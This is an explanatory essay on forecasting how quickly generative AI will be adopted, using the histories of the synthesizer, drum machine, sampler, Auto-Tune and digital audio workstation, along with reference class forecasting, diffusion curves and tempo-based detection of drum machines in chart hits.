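# Forecasting the uptake of generative AI from the history of music technology

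## The forecasting question and the five music technologies

Generative AI is software that learns from a large stock of existing works and produces text, images, code or audio from a prompt. A prompt of a few words can be enough. WBUR (2026) described a session at Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that runs an AI song generator. The chief executive, Mikey Shulman, and a research scientist typed a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute) and got back a rhythm track without playing an instrument.

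Illustrators, programmers, translators and lawyers now have generative AI tools that work in much the same way. Employers, unions, schools and investors want to know how many years these tools will take to become ordinary in creative and professional work. "Ordinary" can mean adoption or normalization, and one can happen without the other. Adoption is regular use of a tool by a stated group, and normalization is the point at which people who use the tool no longer have to defend or disclose it.

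The history of recorded music may help forecast the uptake of generative AI. Since the 1960s, recorded music has adopted the synthesizer, the drum machine, the sampler, Auto-Tune and the digital audio workstation. Each started with a few users and spread almost everywhere, in most cases despite open opposition. If the five spread at similar speeds, their histories give a rough timetable for the next contested tool. That timetable is much less useful if the speeds differed widely or depended on conditions specific to music.

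### What the five tools do

A synthesizer makes sound electronically, whereas a violin or trumpet makes it with a vibrating string or column of air. The player controls pitch, loudness and tone colour, usually from a keyboard, so one keyboardist can play parts that producers once hired a string or brass section to play. The American engineer Robert Moog took his first synthesizer orders in 1964.

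A drum machine plays percussion patterns at a steady tempo. It took over the drummer's timekeeping and, on many records, the whole drum part. The organ maker Wurlitzer released the first commercial model, the Sideman, in 1959 for people who wanted accompaniment at the organ. Phil Collins used a much later machine, the Roland CR-78, on "In the Air Tonight", an example cited in GZERO Media's *A legal battle awaits AI songwriters*. Studios still used drummers. According to Aeon's *What drum machines can teach us about artificial intelligence*, producers who wanted more control had musicians play to a click track, a metronome pulse that engineers could delete afterwards, and they prized drummers who could play slightly ahead of or behind it and still sound human.

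A sampler records a fragment of sound and lets a musician cut it, loop it and replay it at other pitches. A producer can then reuse a performance without hiring anyone to play it again. GZERO Media cites "La Di Da Di", a 1985 hip-hop track by Doug E. Fresh and Slick Rick that Snoop Dogg, Miley Cyrus and Beyoncé have all sampled or referenced. Histories of the digital sampler usually start with the Australian-made Fairlight CMI, on sale from 1979. The Mellotron, a keyboard that played strips of magnetic tape, had done a similar job since 1963.

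Auto-Tune is software that shifts a sung note to the nearest correct pitch. Before Antares Audio Technologies began selling it in 1997, a singer who missed a note sang it again, or an engineer pieced together a good performance from several takes. Auto-Tune replaced most of that work. At extreme settings the correction is audible, as on Cher's "Believe".

A digital audio workstation, or DAW, is software that records, edits and mixes music on a computer. It replaced the tape machine and much of the work of engineers who cut and spliced tape by hand. The Californian company Digidesign started selling Sound Tools, a two-track system for the Macintosh, in 1989 and followed it with Pro Tools in 1991.

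These are all dates of first sale, which can come long before most musicians can afford the product. The Fairlight, for example, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### "AI is the new sampler"

The French DJ and producer David Guetta compared AI with earlier music technologies in February 2023, in the BBC's *David Guetta says the future of music is in AI*. Guetta argued that there would be no acid house without the Roland TB-303 bass synthesizer or the TR-909 drum machine, and no hip-hop without the sampler. He said AI might define new styles in the same way, because "every new music style comes from a new technology".

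Others compare generative AI to a different technology from the same list. Patrick Bourget, a vice-president at the music software company LANDR, likens it to sampling. The American producer Timbaland chose Auto-Tune. MusicRadar's *This is not something to be afraid of* reports that Timbaland, who had just become a Suno partner, compared the complaints about how Suno trained its models with the early criticism of pitch correction.

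By June 2025 Timbaland was also defending AI music by comparing it to sampling. AllHipHop's *Timbaland Changes His Tune As Backlash Over AI Artist Intensifies* dates the quarrel to the week he launched TaTa, an AI-generated performer. The engineer and producer Young Guru took the other side in a four-hour livestream that followed. According to RouteNote's *Timbaland AI controversy livestream with Young Guru sparks heated debate*, he answered that a sample comes from music that people made and keeps their creative fingerprint.

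The writer and musician Carrie Marshall rejects the comparison in TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026). She accepts the history, recalling that members of the UK Musicians' Union wanted to ban synthesizers and drum machines in 1982 and citing the 1960s calls to ban the Mellotron and the later hostility to Auto-Tune. But she objects that those tools helped musicians make music, whereas a generator turns out complete tracks in quantities that can crowd human artists off playlists and cut their income. Chris Dalla Riva accepts more of the parallel in *Don't Believe the AI Lies*, finding much of the criticism of AI similar to what people once said about radio, synthesizers and drum machines. But Dalla Riva argues that Suno, unlike a drum machine, cannot work without other people's recordings.

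The two camps largely agree about what happened to the older tools but disagree about whether generative AI belongs in the same group. Much of the critics' case also concerns AI's effect on musicians' pay and musical culture, which is a separate matter from how fast people will take it up. A tool can spread quickly for the very reasons its critics dislike it, and Dalla Riva thinks this one probably isn't going away. On the other side, Guetta, Bourget and Timbaland predict acceptance in their remarks but don't say how many years it will take.

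### Reference class forecasting

There is an established method for getting from a loose comparison to a dated forecast. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid its foundations in 1979, and the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes its first practical use, on the costs of large transport projects. Flyvbjerg divides it into three steps:

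1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can guide the forecast. It has to be broad enough to mean something statistically and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Compile the outcomes of those cases into a distribution, which shows how often each result occurred. A base rate is a figure read off this distribution: how often, or how fast, something happened across the class.
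3. Place the new case in the distribution, near the middle unless there is good reason to put it elsewhere.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the steps with a story of Kahneman's. A team in Israel was writing a school curriculum, and its members' individual estimates of how long the job would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's expert on curriculum design to recall similar teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent of them had given up and the rest had needed between seven and ten years. The expert rated the present team slightly below the average of those teams. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

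The expert made the first forecast by taking what Kahneman and Tversky call the inside view, looking at the plan, the people and the obstacles and then imagining how things would go. For the second, the expert took the outside view, setting those details aside and looking at how similar efforts had turned out.

Flyvbjerg bases his case for the outside view on the poor record of conventional forecasts. Errors in cost forecasts averaged 44.7 percent for rail projects, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, and forecasts had not improved over the 70 years for which he had data. If poor data or crude models were the cause, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out and errors would shrink as methods improved, but neither happened. Flyvbjerg instead blames optimism bias, an honest tendency to expect things to go better than experience warrants, and strategic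 misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately skew the numbers to win approval. Forecasting directly from past outcomes leaves less room for both.

Experimental evidence supports this too. New college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. Its ratings were 20 percent lower, which was still overconfident but closer to the truth.

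Both biases have counterparts in forecasts of AI. A company that sells a song generator gains if investors expect rapid uptake, and an enthusiast who uses one every day may picture everyone else doing the same. Opponents can err the other way and treat the strength of their own objections as evidence that uptake will be slow. Flyvbjerg's evidence comes from construction projects and from people judging their own prospects, so it doesn't show whether the outside view works as well for the spread of a technology. Flyvbjerg also notes that the method can miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology.

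Forecasters need not ignore what they know about the new case. Kahneman and Tversky's advice was to start from one's own best guess and pull it toward the average of the class. A common way to write the adjustment is

forecast = m + r × (g − m)

where m is the average of the class, g is the forecaster's own guess, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well such guesses have tracked results in the past. Suppose earlier tools took 15 years on average to reach some level of use, and a forecaster expects the new one to take 5. If guesses of this kind have been only weakly reliable, say r = 0.2, the forecast becomes 15 + 0.2 × (5 − 15), or 13 years. With r = 0.8 it would be 7. Nearly everything turns on r, and for AI nobody has a long record from which to calculate it. The range around the forecast should also widen to match the spread of the class.

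In 2004 the British Department for Transport and the Treasury decided to use reference classes to appraise large transport projects, and planners now add a percentage to their cost estimates based on how far past projects overran. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) contains a sensible rule: an unbiased estimate based on a project's own details should either match the outside view or come with very robust evidence for the difference.

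The expert's reference class in the curriculum story included the teams that gave up, so it gave a chance of failure as well as a likely duration. The five music tools all succeeded, so they can indicate how long a tool takes to spread if it does spread, but not how likely it is to spread. The player piano, a piano that plays itself from a perforated paper roll, is a reminder that a music tool can also fail. Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* treats it as a relevant precedent, suggesting that AI music could end up as the same sort of novelty or become a real substitute for songs that people write.

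### Diffusion curves and calibration

To compile outcomes for a tool, a forecaster has to record how it spread. The standard way is a diffusion curve, which plots the share of a group that has adopted the tool against time. In an invented example, a region has 200 wedding photographers, and a new program for retouching pictures is first sold in 2000. An adopter is a photographer who uses the program regularly, so someone who tried it once at a trade fair doesn't count.

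| Year | Adopters (of 200) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2 | 1% |
| 2004 | 7 | 4% |
| 2006 | 20 | 10% |
| 2008 | 50 | 25% |
| 2010 | 100 | 50% |
| 2012 | 150 | 75% |
| 2014 | 180 | 90% |

The line through these points is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first, when few photographers know anyone who uses the program, fastest around the halfway mark, and slow again once most of the remaining non-users don't want it. The ratio of users to non-users triples every two years, rising from 1:9 in 2006 to 9:1 in 2014. The 10–90 time, the number of years a tool takes to spread from 10 to 90 percent of its group, is therefore eight years.

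The time a tool takes to spread also depends on the clock start, the event from which the forecaster counts. Counting from its first sale in 2000, the program took ten years to reach half the photographers. If the early version cost as much as a car and an affordable one appeared in 2005, counting from the affordable version gives five years. Both figures are correct, but an average across several tools is meaningless if it mixes different kinds of clock start. The choice matters for the sampler because the Mellotron and the Fairlight are 16 years apart. It also matters for generative AI, because researchers and a few businesses had text generators for years before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

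The early years of a curve are also hard to interpret. In 2004 the program had seven regular users. A program that would stall for good at 30 photographers could easily have had seven at the same stage, and the first few points would not reliably distinguish the two. At that stage the histories of comparable tools may be more informative than the new tool's own numbers.

Suppose that in 2004 a forecaster had given an 80 percent chance that at least half the photographers would use the program by 2012. Three-quarters of them did, so the forecast came true. We learn little about the forecaster from this, because a rival who had said 55 or 99 percent would also have been right. The test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about eight in ten of them happen. Checking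 this takes many forecasts, because with only five, a single miss changes the success rate by twenty percentage points.

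## Choosing a measure of adoption: the synthesizer, 1964 to 1990

Records of real tools are messier than those of the invented retouching program. Before using the synthesizer as a precedent, a forecaster has to decide what to count, among whom, and from when.

Sales records show how many units were sold. A survey can show the share of musicians who use the instrument, once "musician" is defined. Recordings show its prevalence in hits, the share of a year's charting songs on which a listener can hear it. The possible starting dates for measuring the synthesizer's adoption are 19 years apart.

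### From Moog's workshop to the DX7

There are few written records of the first synthesizers, so Pinch and Trocco (1998), in *The Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer*, relied mainly on interviews with the people who built, sold and played them. Robert Moog was running a small shop in Trumansburg, New York, when the experimental composer Herb Deutsch visited in the spring of 1964. Moog wired up an amplifier and two oscillators, which generate tones. Each unit was controlled by a voltage, so the output of one could control another. Feeding a slowly varying oscillator into a second one produced vibrato. Cheap transistors made the design practical. Moog remembered a box of thirty silicon transistors costing $1,000 in 1957, and by 1964 he could buy a single transistor for 25 cents.

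For three years Robert Moog sold modules to order, mostly to composers of electronic music. In 1967 he began offering complete systems at about $10,000 each, and his catalogue used the word "synthesizer" for the first time. Studios and a few wealthy musicians bought them. Players had to connect the modules with cords to get a sound and reconnect them to get a different one. On stage this took so long that Mother Mallard, an early synthesizer band from Ithaca, showed cartoons between pieces.

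In November 1968 Wendy Carlos released *Switched-On Bach*, an album of Bach played on Moog's system, and it became one of the best-selling classical records ever made. Moog received many orders, and the musicians' union began to worry about jobs. Walter Sear, a Broadway tuba player who was Moog's New York representative, sold forty modular systems to commercial music producers in 1969, and his counterpart on the West Coast sold more. It was the only year the Trumansburg company made a profit. The buyers hoped to repeat Carlos's success, but none did, and in 1970 the market for modular systems collapsed. A year later Moog had to sell the business, along with his name.

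This industry was tiny even at its height. Thom Holmes, a historian of electronic music, estimates in the Bob Moog Foundation's *The Moog Modular 1967–1970* that worldwide retail sales of synthesizers were about $2 million in 1970. Four companies made them, and Moog had 90 percent of the market. At $10,000 a system, that would be about 200 instruments.

Moog's company had by then designed a smaller synthesizer, the Minimoog, which launched in late 1970 with a built-in keyboard and fixed internal wiring in place of the cords. Dave Smith, who later designed synthesizers himself, said in Red Bull Music Academy's interview *Dave Smith* that it cost $1,500, enough to buy a new car, though not a good one. Music shops had never stocked a synthesizer, and *From Technology Studies to Sound Studies* (Pinch, 2019) describes how Moog's salesmen persuaded them. The salesmen looked for club musicians who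 already played the electric piano or organ, lent them a Minimoog, and marked the settings of its 43 knobs and switches with coloured tape. Once a musician wanted to buy one, the salesman arranged a loan, usually with a girlfriend or mother putting up the money, and took the new customer to meet the shop owner. According to *Good Vibration*, a study of the Minimoog's place in the synthesizer's history, only 12,000 had shipped when production ended in 1981.

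The Minimoog played one note at a time and could not store a sound. *Who Are You?…I Really Wanna Know* (Anthony, Nelson and Tripsas, 2016) dates the first synthesizers that could play several notes at once, and the first with a memory, to 1975. Digital sound generation reached the mainstream market in 1982. Yamaha's DX7 had all of these features in 1983, at a list price under $2,000, according to the Bob Moog Foundation's *Timeline of Synthesis, Part 2*. It cost about a tenth as much as the GS1, a digital keyboard Yamaha had introduced two years earlier. The DX7 was hard to program, and most owners relied on its presets, sounds stored at the factory that a player could call up by pressing a button.

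### Why the keyboard version won

Moog had a rival from the start in Don Buchla, who independently built modular, voltage-controlled instruments in San Francisco. Buchla refused to give them a conventional keyboard and used touch-sensitive pads instead. He saw no reason to control electronic sound with a device invented to make hammers strike strings. When he did try a keyboard, its familiar twelve notes made him drift back toward the music he was trying to escape.

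Moog had no such convictions. He saw the keyboard as one controller among several and also built a ribbon that the player stroked with a finger, but musicians asked for keyboards and he supplied them. Pinch and Trocco attribute much of the outcome to this difference in attitude. Moog came from a tradition of mass production and saw himself as a toolmaker. Buchla was a musician who built to order and held to his principles, even if that kept his instruments out of most players' reach.

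Several other factors favored Moog's keyboard synthesizers over Buchla's instruments. Moog built his system so that a change of one volt moved the pitch by an octave, and ARP in Boston and EMS in London adopted versions of the same standard. Buchla had no use for it because his instruments lacked a conventional keyboard. The best-known record made on a Moog was of Bach's music, while the best-known record made on a Buchla, Morton Subotnick's *Silver Apples of the Moon*, had sounds that few listeners could categorize. The salesmen who took Minimoogs round the clubs could also draw on thousands of people who already played a keyboard, whereas Buchla had no existing players to sell to.

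Holmes, in *How technology and musical artistry influence one another*, gives more credit to engineering. He argues that Moog succeeded because he solved the problems of size, stability and control, built to a consistent quality, and used handsome walnut cabinets that reassured traditional musicians. Size seems the weakest explanation of why Moog beat Buchla, since both men used transistors and built compact modules. Control is the strongest, and it again suggests that the keyboard mattered.

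The version of the synthesizer that spread was the one that required the least new learning from people who already played an instrument. It was also narrower than the one its pioneers had imagined. Andrew Nelson, writing for the American Sociological Association, notes that the keyboard encouraged people to play the synthesizer like a piano and sometimes to imitate one. A forecaster in 1966 who had defined the new tool as Buchla's instrument would have predicted a mass market that never came. Buchla's is one of many instruments that seldom appear in lists of precedents. Generative AI presents the same problem of definition. A count of chatbot visits alone will miss the translator whose usual software has started to offer machine-written drafts. If the synthesizer is any guide, most people may end up using the built-in version.

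### Units sold

Sales figures can be unreliable, even though they look like the most objective of the three measures. For the DX7, Megan Lavengood's *What Makes It Sound ’80s?* gives about 150,000 sold between 1983 and 1986, and the Bob Moog Foundation's timeline gives more than 100,000. Reid's *The Yamaha DX1 & Its Successors* (2001) gives around 200,000, and Yamaha's *FM Tone Generators and the Dawn of Home Music Production* gives about 420,000 worldwide.

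The figures differ mostly in what they include. Lavengood counts only the original DX7, over the years when Yamaha made it. Reid's 200,000 covers "the DXs and TXs", which included keyboards from the DX1, at over £10,000, to the small DX100, as well as the TX modules, which had no keyboard. It is therefore not a sales figure for the DX7 alone. Yamaha's 420,000 covers the DX7 and the other instruments in the DX series, including the DX7II, which replaced the original in 1986. Reid's figure probably stops earlier, since he gives it just before he discusses the DX7II.

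The later models may not explain the whole gap. They would have to account for some 220,000 sales, but Reid says they never had the appeal of the original and that by late 1987 players were buying Roland's D-50 instead. Yamaha has the best access to the shipping records, but it also has an interest in reporting a large number. For a forecast, the DX7 figure comparable to the Minimoog's 12,000 is about 150,000, since each is the total for a single model. The DX7 sold roughly forty times as many units per year on sale as the Minimoog.

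Sales revenue is also an unreliable measure. Pinch and Trocco write that synthesizers were a $3 billion business in the United States by 1990. Anthony and colleagues plot annual American sales from 1973 to 1990, as recorded by the National Association of Music Merchants, the instrument industry's trade body, on a chart whose dollar scale stops at $400 million. The $3 billion figure must either be a mistake or cover a much wider class of electronic instruments. A forecaster who used it as the final level of the diffusion curve would understate how far adoption had progressed in every earlier year by a factor of at least seven.

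Even accurate sales figures record purchases and are a poor measure of use. Holmes has collected 223 commercial recordings made with the Moog modular between 1967 and 1970. By his percentages, about 16 came out in 1967, 47 in 1968, 62 in 1969 and 98 in 1970, so releases peaked in the year that sales collapsed. Studios kept using the systems they had bought, and records came out months after they were recorded. In 1970 an analyst would have concluded from orders alone that the synthesizer was a fad, and from record releases alone that it was booming. Modular systems were in decline, but the wider adoption of synthesizers had barely begun.

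A few instruments can also reach many listeners. Two musicians, Paul Beaver and Bernie Krause, operated the Moog on 30 percent of Holmes's recordings, and 60 percent of those made in London used George Harrison's own instrument. Conversely, one person may buy several units. The film composer Jerry Goldsmith told *Keyboard* magazine in 1985 that some people thought a rack of three or four DX7s was all anyone needed. Software subscriptions have both problems, since colleagues share an account and companies pay for accounts that nobody uses.

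### Share of musicians

For most questions about work, the natural measure of adoption is the share of people in an occupation who regularly use a tool. This is also the hardest measure to recover for the synthesizer, because historians have had to work from sales, records and interviews. Dividing sales by the number of musicians gives a result that depends on which musicians are counted. Suppose that each of the 150,000 DX7s had a different owner, and that there were 500,000 working keyboard players and five million people who played at home. The owners would equal 30 percent of the first group or 3 percent of the second, so a forecaster could describe the same sales as wide adoption or as a slow start.

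The trade press did run surveys, but keen readers were the most likely to answer them. In one Sound On Sound reader survey, 21.8 percent of the 1,734 respondents had bought a new keyboard synthesizer in the previous year. Because the respondents all read a magazine about recording equipment, the figure is good evidence about enthusiasts but very weak evidence about other musicians, such as violinists. Surveys of AI use have the same flaw when a software company polls its own customers.

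Adoption also varied by location. In a 1985 article that Lavengood quotes, Moog described a demonstration of a cheap Korg synthesizer to about a hundred musicians in Asheville, North Carolina. Until then, a musician in Asheville had to drive three hours to Charlotte to buy a synthesizer. Moog called the change "democratization". Commercial producers in New York were buying synthesizers in 1969, about fifteen years earlier, and either group would be a reasonable denominator for measuring adoption.

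### Prevalence in hits

Recordings avoid some of these problems because they survive and anyone can listen to them again. Lavengood took the songs that reached number one on *Billboard* magazine's pop, country and R&B charts in 1986, when the DX7 had been on the market for about three years, and noted which ones use E. PIANO 1, its electric piano preset. The preset is on 39 percent of the pop number ones, 40 percent of the country ones and 61 percent of the R&B ones.

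These percentages underestimate how far synthesizers in general had spread, because they leave out songs that used only other DX7 sounds or other makers' synthesizers. They are also rough, because a weekly chart has at most 52 or 53 number ones in a year, so a single song moves the result by about two percentage points or more. The country figure is perhaps the most informative, because country music had no particular attachment to electronic sound, yet its number ones used the preset as often as pop's did.

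The Pudding's *The Musical Diversity of Pop Songs* measured how prominent synthesizers were in the number-one songs of the 1980s. The online magazine used data from Pandora, a music streaming company whose analysts score songs on 400 attributes, including the prominence of particular instruments. Synthesizer use peaked in 1984, when synthesizers were prominent in every number one. The scores should be more consistent than a casual listener's judgments because trained analysts apply one scheme to all the songs. But the scores are confidential, so outsiders can't check how prominent a synthesizer must be to count.

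The Pudding's figure for 1984, 100 percent, is the share of number ones in which a synthesizer of any kind was prominent. Lavengood's figure for 1986, 39 percent, is the share that contained one particular sound from one model. Putting both on one chart would show a collapse in synthesizer use that did not happen.

Fashion also affects how often synthesizers appear in hits. Producers can tire of a sound while sales of the instrument that makes it are still growing. According to Anthony and colleagues, American synthesizer sales were still growing strongly after the peak year in The Pudding's data and slowed only around 1987. Number ones are also a small group of songs, made with large budgets and often by the same few producers, so synthesizer use in them can be well ahead of use among ordinary musicians.

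Listeners also miss some uses of the synthesizer. The Silo's *Vinyl Records Reconstruct History Of Moog Synthesizer* points out that many early Moog recordings did not credit the instrument, and Holmes's count has risen as he found more. In the Bob Moog Foundation's *The First Moog Synthesizer Recordings*, he counted no more than ten Moog records released by January 1968, while his later archive has about 16 from 1967 alone. The problem grows as a tool improves. Pinch and Trocco note that engineers worked for years to make synthesizers imitate conventional instruments, until for most purposes nobody could tell the difference. A count made by ear would then show use levelling off when it was still rising. AI-generated text and music already pose this problem, and detection software only partly solves it.

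### Where the clock starts

The synthesizer's time to adoption depends even more on the starting event than on the measure. The table shows the time from each of four possible starting events to each of the two years for which there is a count of hits. The 1983 prices are adjusted for US consumer price inflation.

| Clock start | Price then | In 1983 dollars | Years to 1984 (a synthesizer in every number one) | Years to 1986 (DX7 preset in 39–61% of number ones) |
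|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Moog's first modules | made to order | – | 20 | 22 |
| 1967, complete Moog systems | about $10,000 | about $30,000 | 17 | 19 |
| 1970, Minimoog | about $1,500 | about $3,900 | 14 | 16 |
| 1983, DX7 | under $2,000 | under $2,000 | 1 | 3 |

The cell that credits the DX7 with putting a synthesizer in every number one within a year is misleading, because many of those hits used older instruments, such as the Roland Jupiter-8 of 1981. The start and finish of an adoption period have to refer to the same thing. Synthesizers as a class took 20 years from Moog's first modules to reach every number one, while the DX7 took three years to get a single preset into 40 to 60 percent of number ones. A writer can therefore make AI adoption look slow or fast by choosing one measure or the other.

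Even the early dates are open to argument. Pinch and Trocco start with the modules of 1964, while Anthony and colleagues date the first commercial synthesizers to 1966 and say there was no market as such until the 1970s. The merchants' association began tracking sales only in 1973, when it decided that the instrument had gone from an "electronic curiosity" to a potential "viable market". Counting from 1973 gives 11 years to 1984.

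Counting from the first affordable product invites hindsight, because a forecaster may pick the product that later took off, and adoption measured from that point will always look quick. In 1971 the affordable synthesizer was the Minimoog, which cost a small fraction of the price of a modular system and which musicians could buy in a shop. It looks like a false start only because later instruments like the DX7 succeeded.

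The solution is to choose the rule for the start date before looking at the sales. One possible rule sets it at the point when an ordinary member of the group can buy the tool from the usual suppliers, pay for it without a special loan, and use it without special training. The Minimoog meets only the first condition, given the loans and the coloured tape. The DX7 meets all three, at least for players content with the presets. Korg's PolySix, a slightly older instrument at a comparable price, would move the start back to 1981, which is again three years before The Pudding's peak in 1984.

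### Matching the choice to a question about AI

An investor forecasting an AI company's earnings needs something like units sold, meaning paid subscriptions and licences counted from the first sale. But rapid adoption of a tool is little help in predicting which seller will profit. Moog, the company that made the synthesizer famous, had one profitable year, and the big money came in the 1980s, largely to Japanese firms.

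Unions, employers and schools mostly need to know what share of a given occupation uses AI at a stated frequency, such as weekly. Forecasters should time adoption separately for each occupation, starting when a usable and affordable tool for its work appears. That date may differ between illustrators and court interpreters, as it did between producers in New York and keyboard players in Asheville.

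For a record label or a streaming service, prevalence is the better measure. It could be the share of charting songs that contain AI-generated sound or the share of all new uploads that do, and the two may differ greatly. Prevalence in hits shows what successful producers are doing but not how many amateurs have a song generator on their phones, just as the 1986 charts couldn't show how many DX7s amateurs had at home.

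A forecast has to start counting from comparable stages of the two technologies. ChatGPT was free to try and needed no training when it was released in 2022, so the DX7 is a closer match than the Minimoog. The DX7's three years give 2025, while the Minimoog's 14 would give 2036. The synthesizer's full 20 years would give 2042, but they include its long period as laboratory and studio equipment, so they are too long to count from ChatGPT's release. The 20-year figure belongs with AI systems that only researchers and well-funded companies can use today, because those systems have yet to become cheap and simple, which took the synthesizer most of its 20 years.

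## Measuring adoption from recordings: drum machines

Researchers can measure adoption from recordings when nobody has surveyed the people who made them. This method suits drum machines because software can measure how steady a recording's tempo is. A drum machine or sequencer (a device that plays stored notes in strict time) holds its tempo almost perfectly, while a human drummer drifts a little faster and slower, often without meaning to.

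Memory is a poor substitute for recordings when measuring adoption. In Something Else!'s *‘We may have had the first ever’*, John Oates of Hall & Oates suggested that "Kiss on My List" (1981) might have been the first number one with a drum machine. Dalla Riva (2025), in *Stick To The Beat*, names two earlier number ones with drum machines, Sly Stone's "Family Affair" (1971) and Blondie's "Heart of Glass" (1979).

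Expert listeners also misjudge whether a recording used a click track or metronome. A musicologist's 2019 book says that U2 recorded "Where the Streets Have No Name" without a click track, but its tempo is too steady for that. Many listeners, including scholars, have mistaken the tapping on the Beatles' "Blackbird" for a metronome. The engineer remembered it as Paul McCartney's foot, and the tempo varies enough to support his account.

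Dalla Riva's public database of American number ones doesn't settle the matter either. The version released as TidyTuesday's *Billboard Hot 100 Number Ones* (2025) covers August 1958 to January 2025 and has columns for instruments such as the accordion, cowbell and kazoo, but none for the drum machine. Someone would have to go through the songs again to count the number ones that use drum machines.

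### From rhythm boxes to the TR-808

The rhythm boxes that followed Wurlitzer's Sideman let the player choose a preset pattern, such as samba or bossa nova, and set its speed. Hits like "Family Affair" and Timmy Thomas's "Why Can't We Live Together" used these boxes in the early 1970s. Don Lewis, an organist and engineer whose one-man electronic act the musicians' union later picketed, rewired his box to play other beats. Ikutaro Kakehashi, who founded the Japanese company Roland in 1972, hired Lewis to help develop programmable machines.

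Roland's CR-78 of 1978 was one of the first drum machines that let people write and save their own patterns, but some users kept to the presets. John Oates remembers a CR-78 on Daryl Hall's piano, set to a preset named Rock 1. A few years later, most owners of the DX7 synthesizer also relied on presets.

The LM-1, released in 1980 by the American designer Roger Linn, played back digital recordings of real drums. It cost about $5,000, and Linn sold roughly 500. His LinnDrum followed in 1982 at about $3,000 and sold about 5,000. Roland's TR-808, also released in 1980, generated its sounds electronically and didn't sound much like a drum kit. It cost about $1,200, and Roland made about 12,000 before ending production in 1983.

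The three models together sold fewer than 20,000 units, about an eighth of the DX7's total. The LinnDrum alone is on "West End Girls", "Faith" and "The Way It Is", all American number ones, but a forecaster looking only at sales would have classed the drum machine as a niche product.

### Telling a machine from a drummer

*Tempo Variability in Billboard Hot 100 Songs, 1966–1995* (Carter and von Appen, 2025) is the most careful attempt to detect drum machines in recordings. Carter and von Appen took the top fifteen songs from *Billboard*'s year-end singles chart for every even year from 1966 to 1994, and added 1979 and 1995 for more detail at crucial points. This gave them 255 recordings, not all of which reached number one. They also picked 168 other songs by hand, dating from 1935 to 2024, to learn what different recording methods look like in the data.

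For each song, audio software located the beats and drew a map of the tempo. Carter and von Appen listened along with a metronome that followed the map, and corrected it where the two came apart. They then worked out the tempo of each pair of bars and calculated the coefficient of variation:

CV = 100 × (standard deviation of those tempos ÷ average tempo)

At 120 beats per minute, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 percent means that the tempo typically differs from its average by about 0.6 beats per minute. Dividing by the average makes slow and fast songs comparable.

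The values fall into rough bands:

| CV | Usual explanation |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | a drum machine, a sequencer or a tape loop |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | a drummer following a click track or a machine |
| 0.5 to 2 | a steady drummer without help |
| above 2 | deliberate tempo changes, or a freer approach |

Carter and von Appen don't estimate an error rate, but they list 18 recordings whose method is known from interviews, books or other accounts, and all 18 fall in the expected band. Tina Turner's "What's Love Got to Do with It", made with a LinnDrum, scores 0.01, and Otis Redding's "(Sittin' On) The Dock of the Bay", made with no aid, scores 0.63. This isn't an independent test, since they used comparisons like these to set the bands.

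Misclassified songs are easy to find near the boundaries. James Gadson played to a click on Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive" so precisely that most of the song scores 0.16, which suggests a machine. Chic's "Le Freak" scores 0.46, inside the click range, although Nile Rodgers says the band never used a click. Hall & Oates's "I Can't Go for That" uses a CR-78 drum machine but scores 0.21, just on the human side of the boundary.

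The oddest case is Culture Club's "Karma Chameleon". Its drums came from a LinnDrum, but a fault made the machine speed up towards the end, and the song scores 0.63. To catch such cases, Carter and von Appen also measure the median change in tempo from one bar to the next. A few large changes barely affect the median, so by this measure the song again looks machine-made.

*Timing and Dynamics of the Rosanna Shuffle* (2024) gives the method some outside support. It analysed Toto's "Rosanna" and found the tempo moving between 82 and 87 beats per minute, with a drift of more than a second in the first 50 seconds. It concluded that the drummer, Jeff Porcaro, played without a click track. Carter and von Appen's CV for the song is 1.61, well inside the unaided range.

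The choice of copy also matters. The original single of Silver Convention's "Fly, Robin, Fly" scores 0.21, but the 2010 remaster scores 0.01 because someone corrected the timing by computer. An analyst who worked from remasters would find machine-like drumming in years when drummers still played the parts. AI raises the same problem because engineers can now run old recordings through AI tools, and an analyst using a detector may then date the tools' use too early.

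### Click tracks first, machines later

Tempo variability fell steeply from 1979. The median CV of each year's top fifteen was 1.51 in 1972 and 0.84 in 1978, then dropped to 0.46 in 1979. It rose to 0.65 in 1980, when the chart included throwbacks such as Queen's rockabilly pastiche "Crazy Little Thing Called Love", then fell to 0.18 by 1986 and 0.03 by 1994.

Because a median doesn't give the share of songs that used an aid, the table below shows how many songs fall under each threshold, based on the values that Carter and von Appen list for every recording.

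| Chart year | Below 0.5 (machine, loop or click) | Below 0.2 (machine or loop) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1974 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| 1976 | 2 of 15 (13%) | 0 |
| 1978 | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) |
| 1979 | 9 (60%) | 1 (7%) |
| 1980 | 7 (47%) | 2 (13%) |
| 1982 | 10 (67%) | 2 (13%) |
| 1984 | 11 (73%) | 5 (33%) |
| 1986 | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) |
| 1988 | 12 (80%) | 6 (40%) |
| 1990 | 13 (87%) | 11 (73%) |
| 1992 | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) |
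| 1994 | 11 (73%) | 10 (67%) |
| 1995 | 13 (87%) | 12 (80%) |

These counts are based on whole recordings. Carter and von Appen count ten songs for 1979 because they judge Donna Summer's "MacArthur Park" by its disco section and leave out the slow introduction. The counts here also exclude ballads that keep strict time until a final slowdown, so the true number in most years from 1984 is probably a song or two higher.

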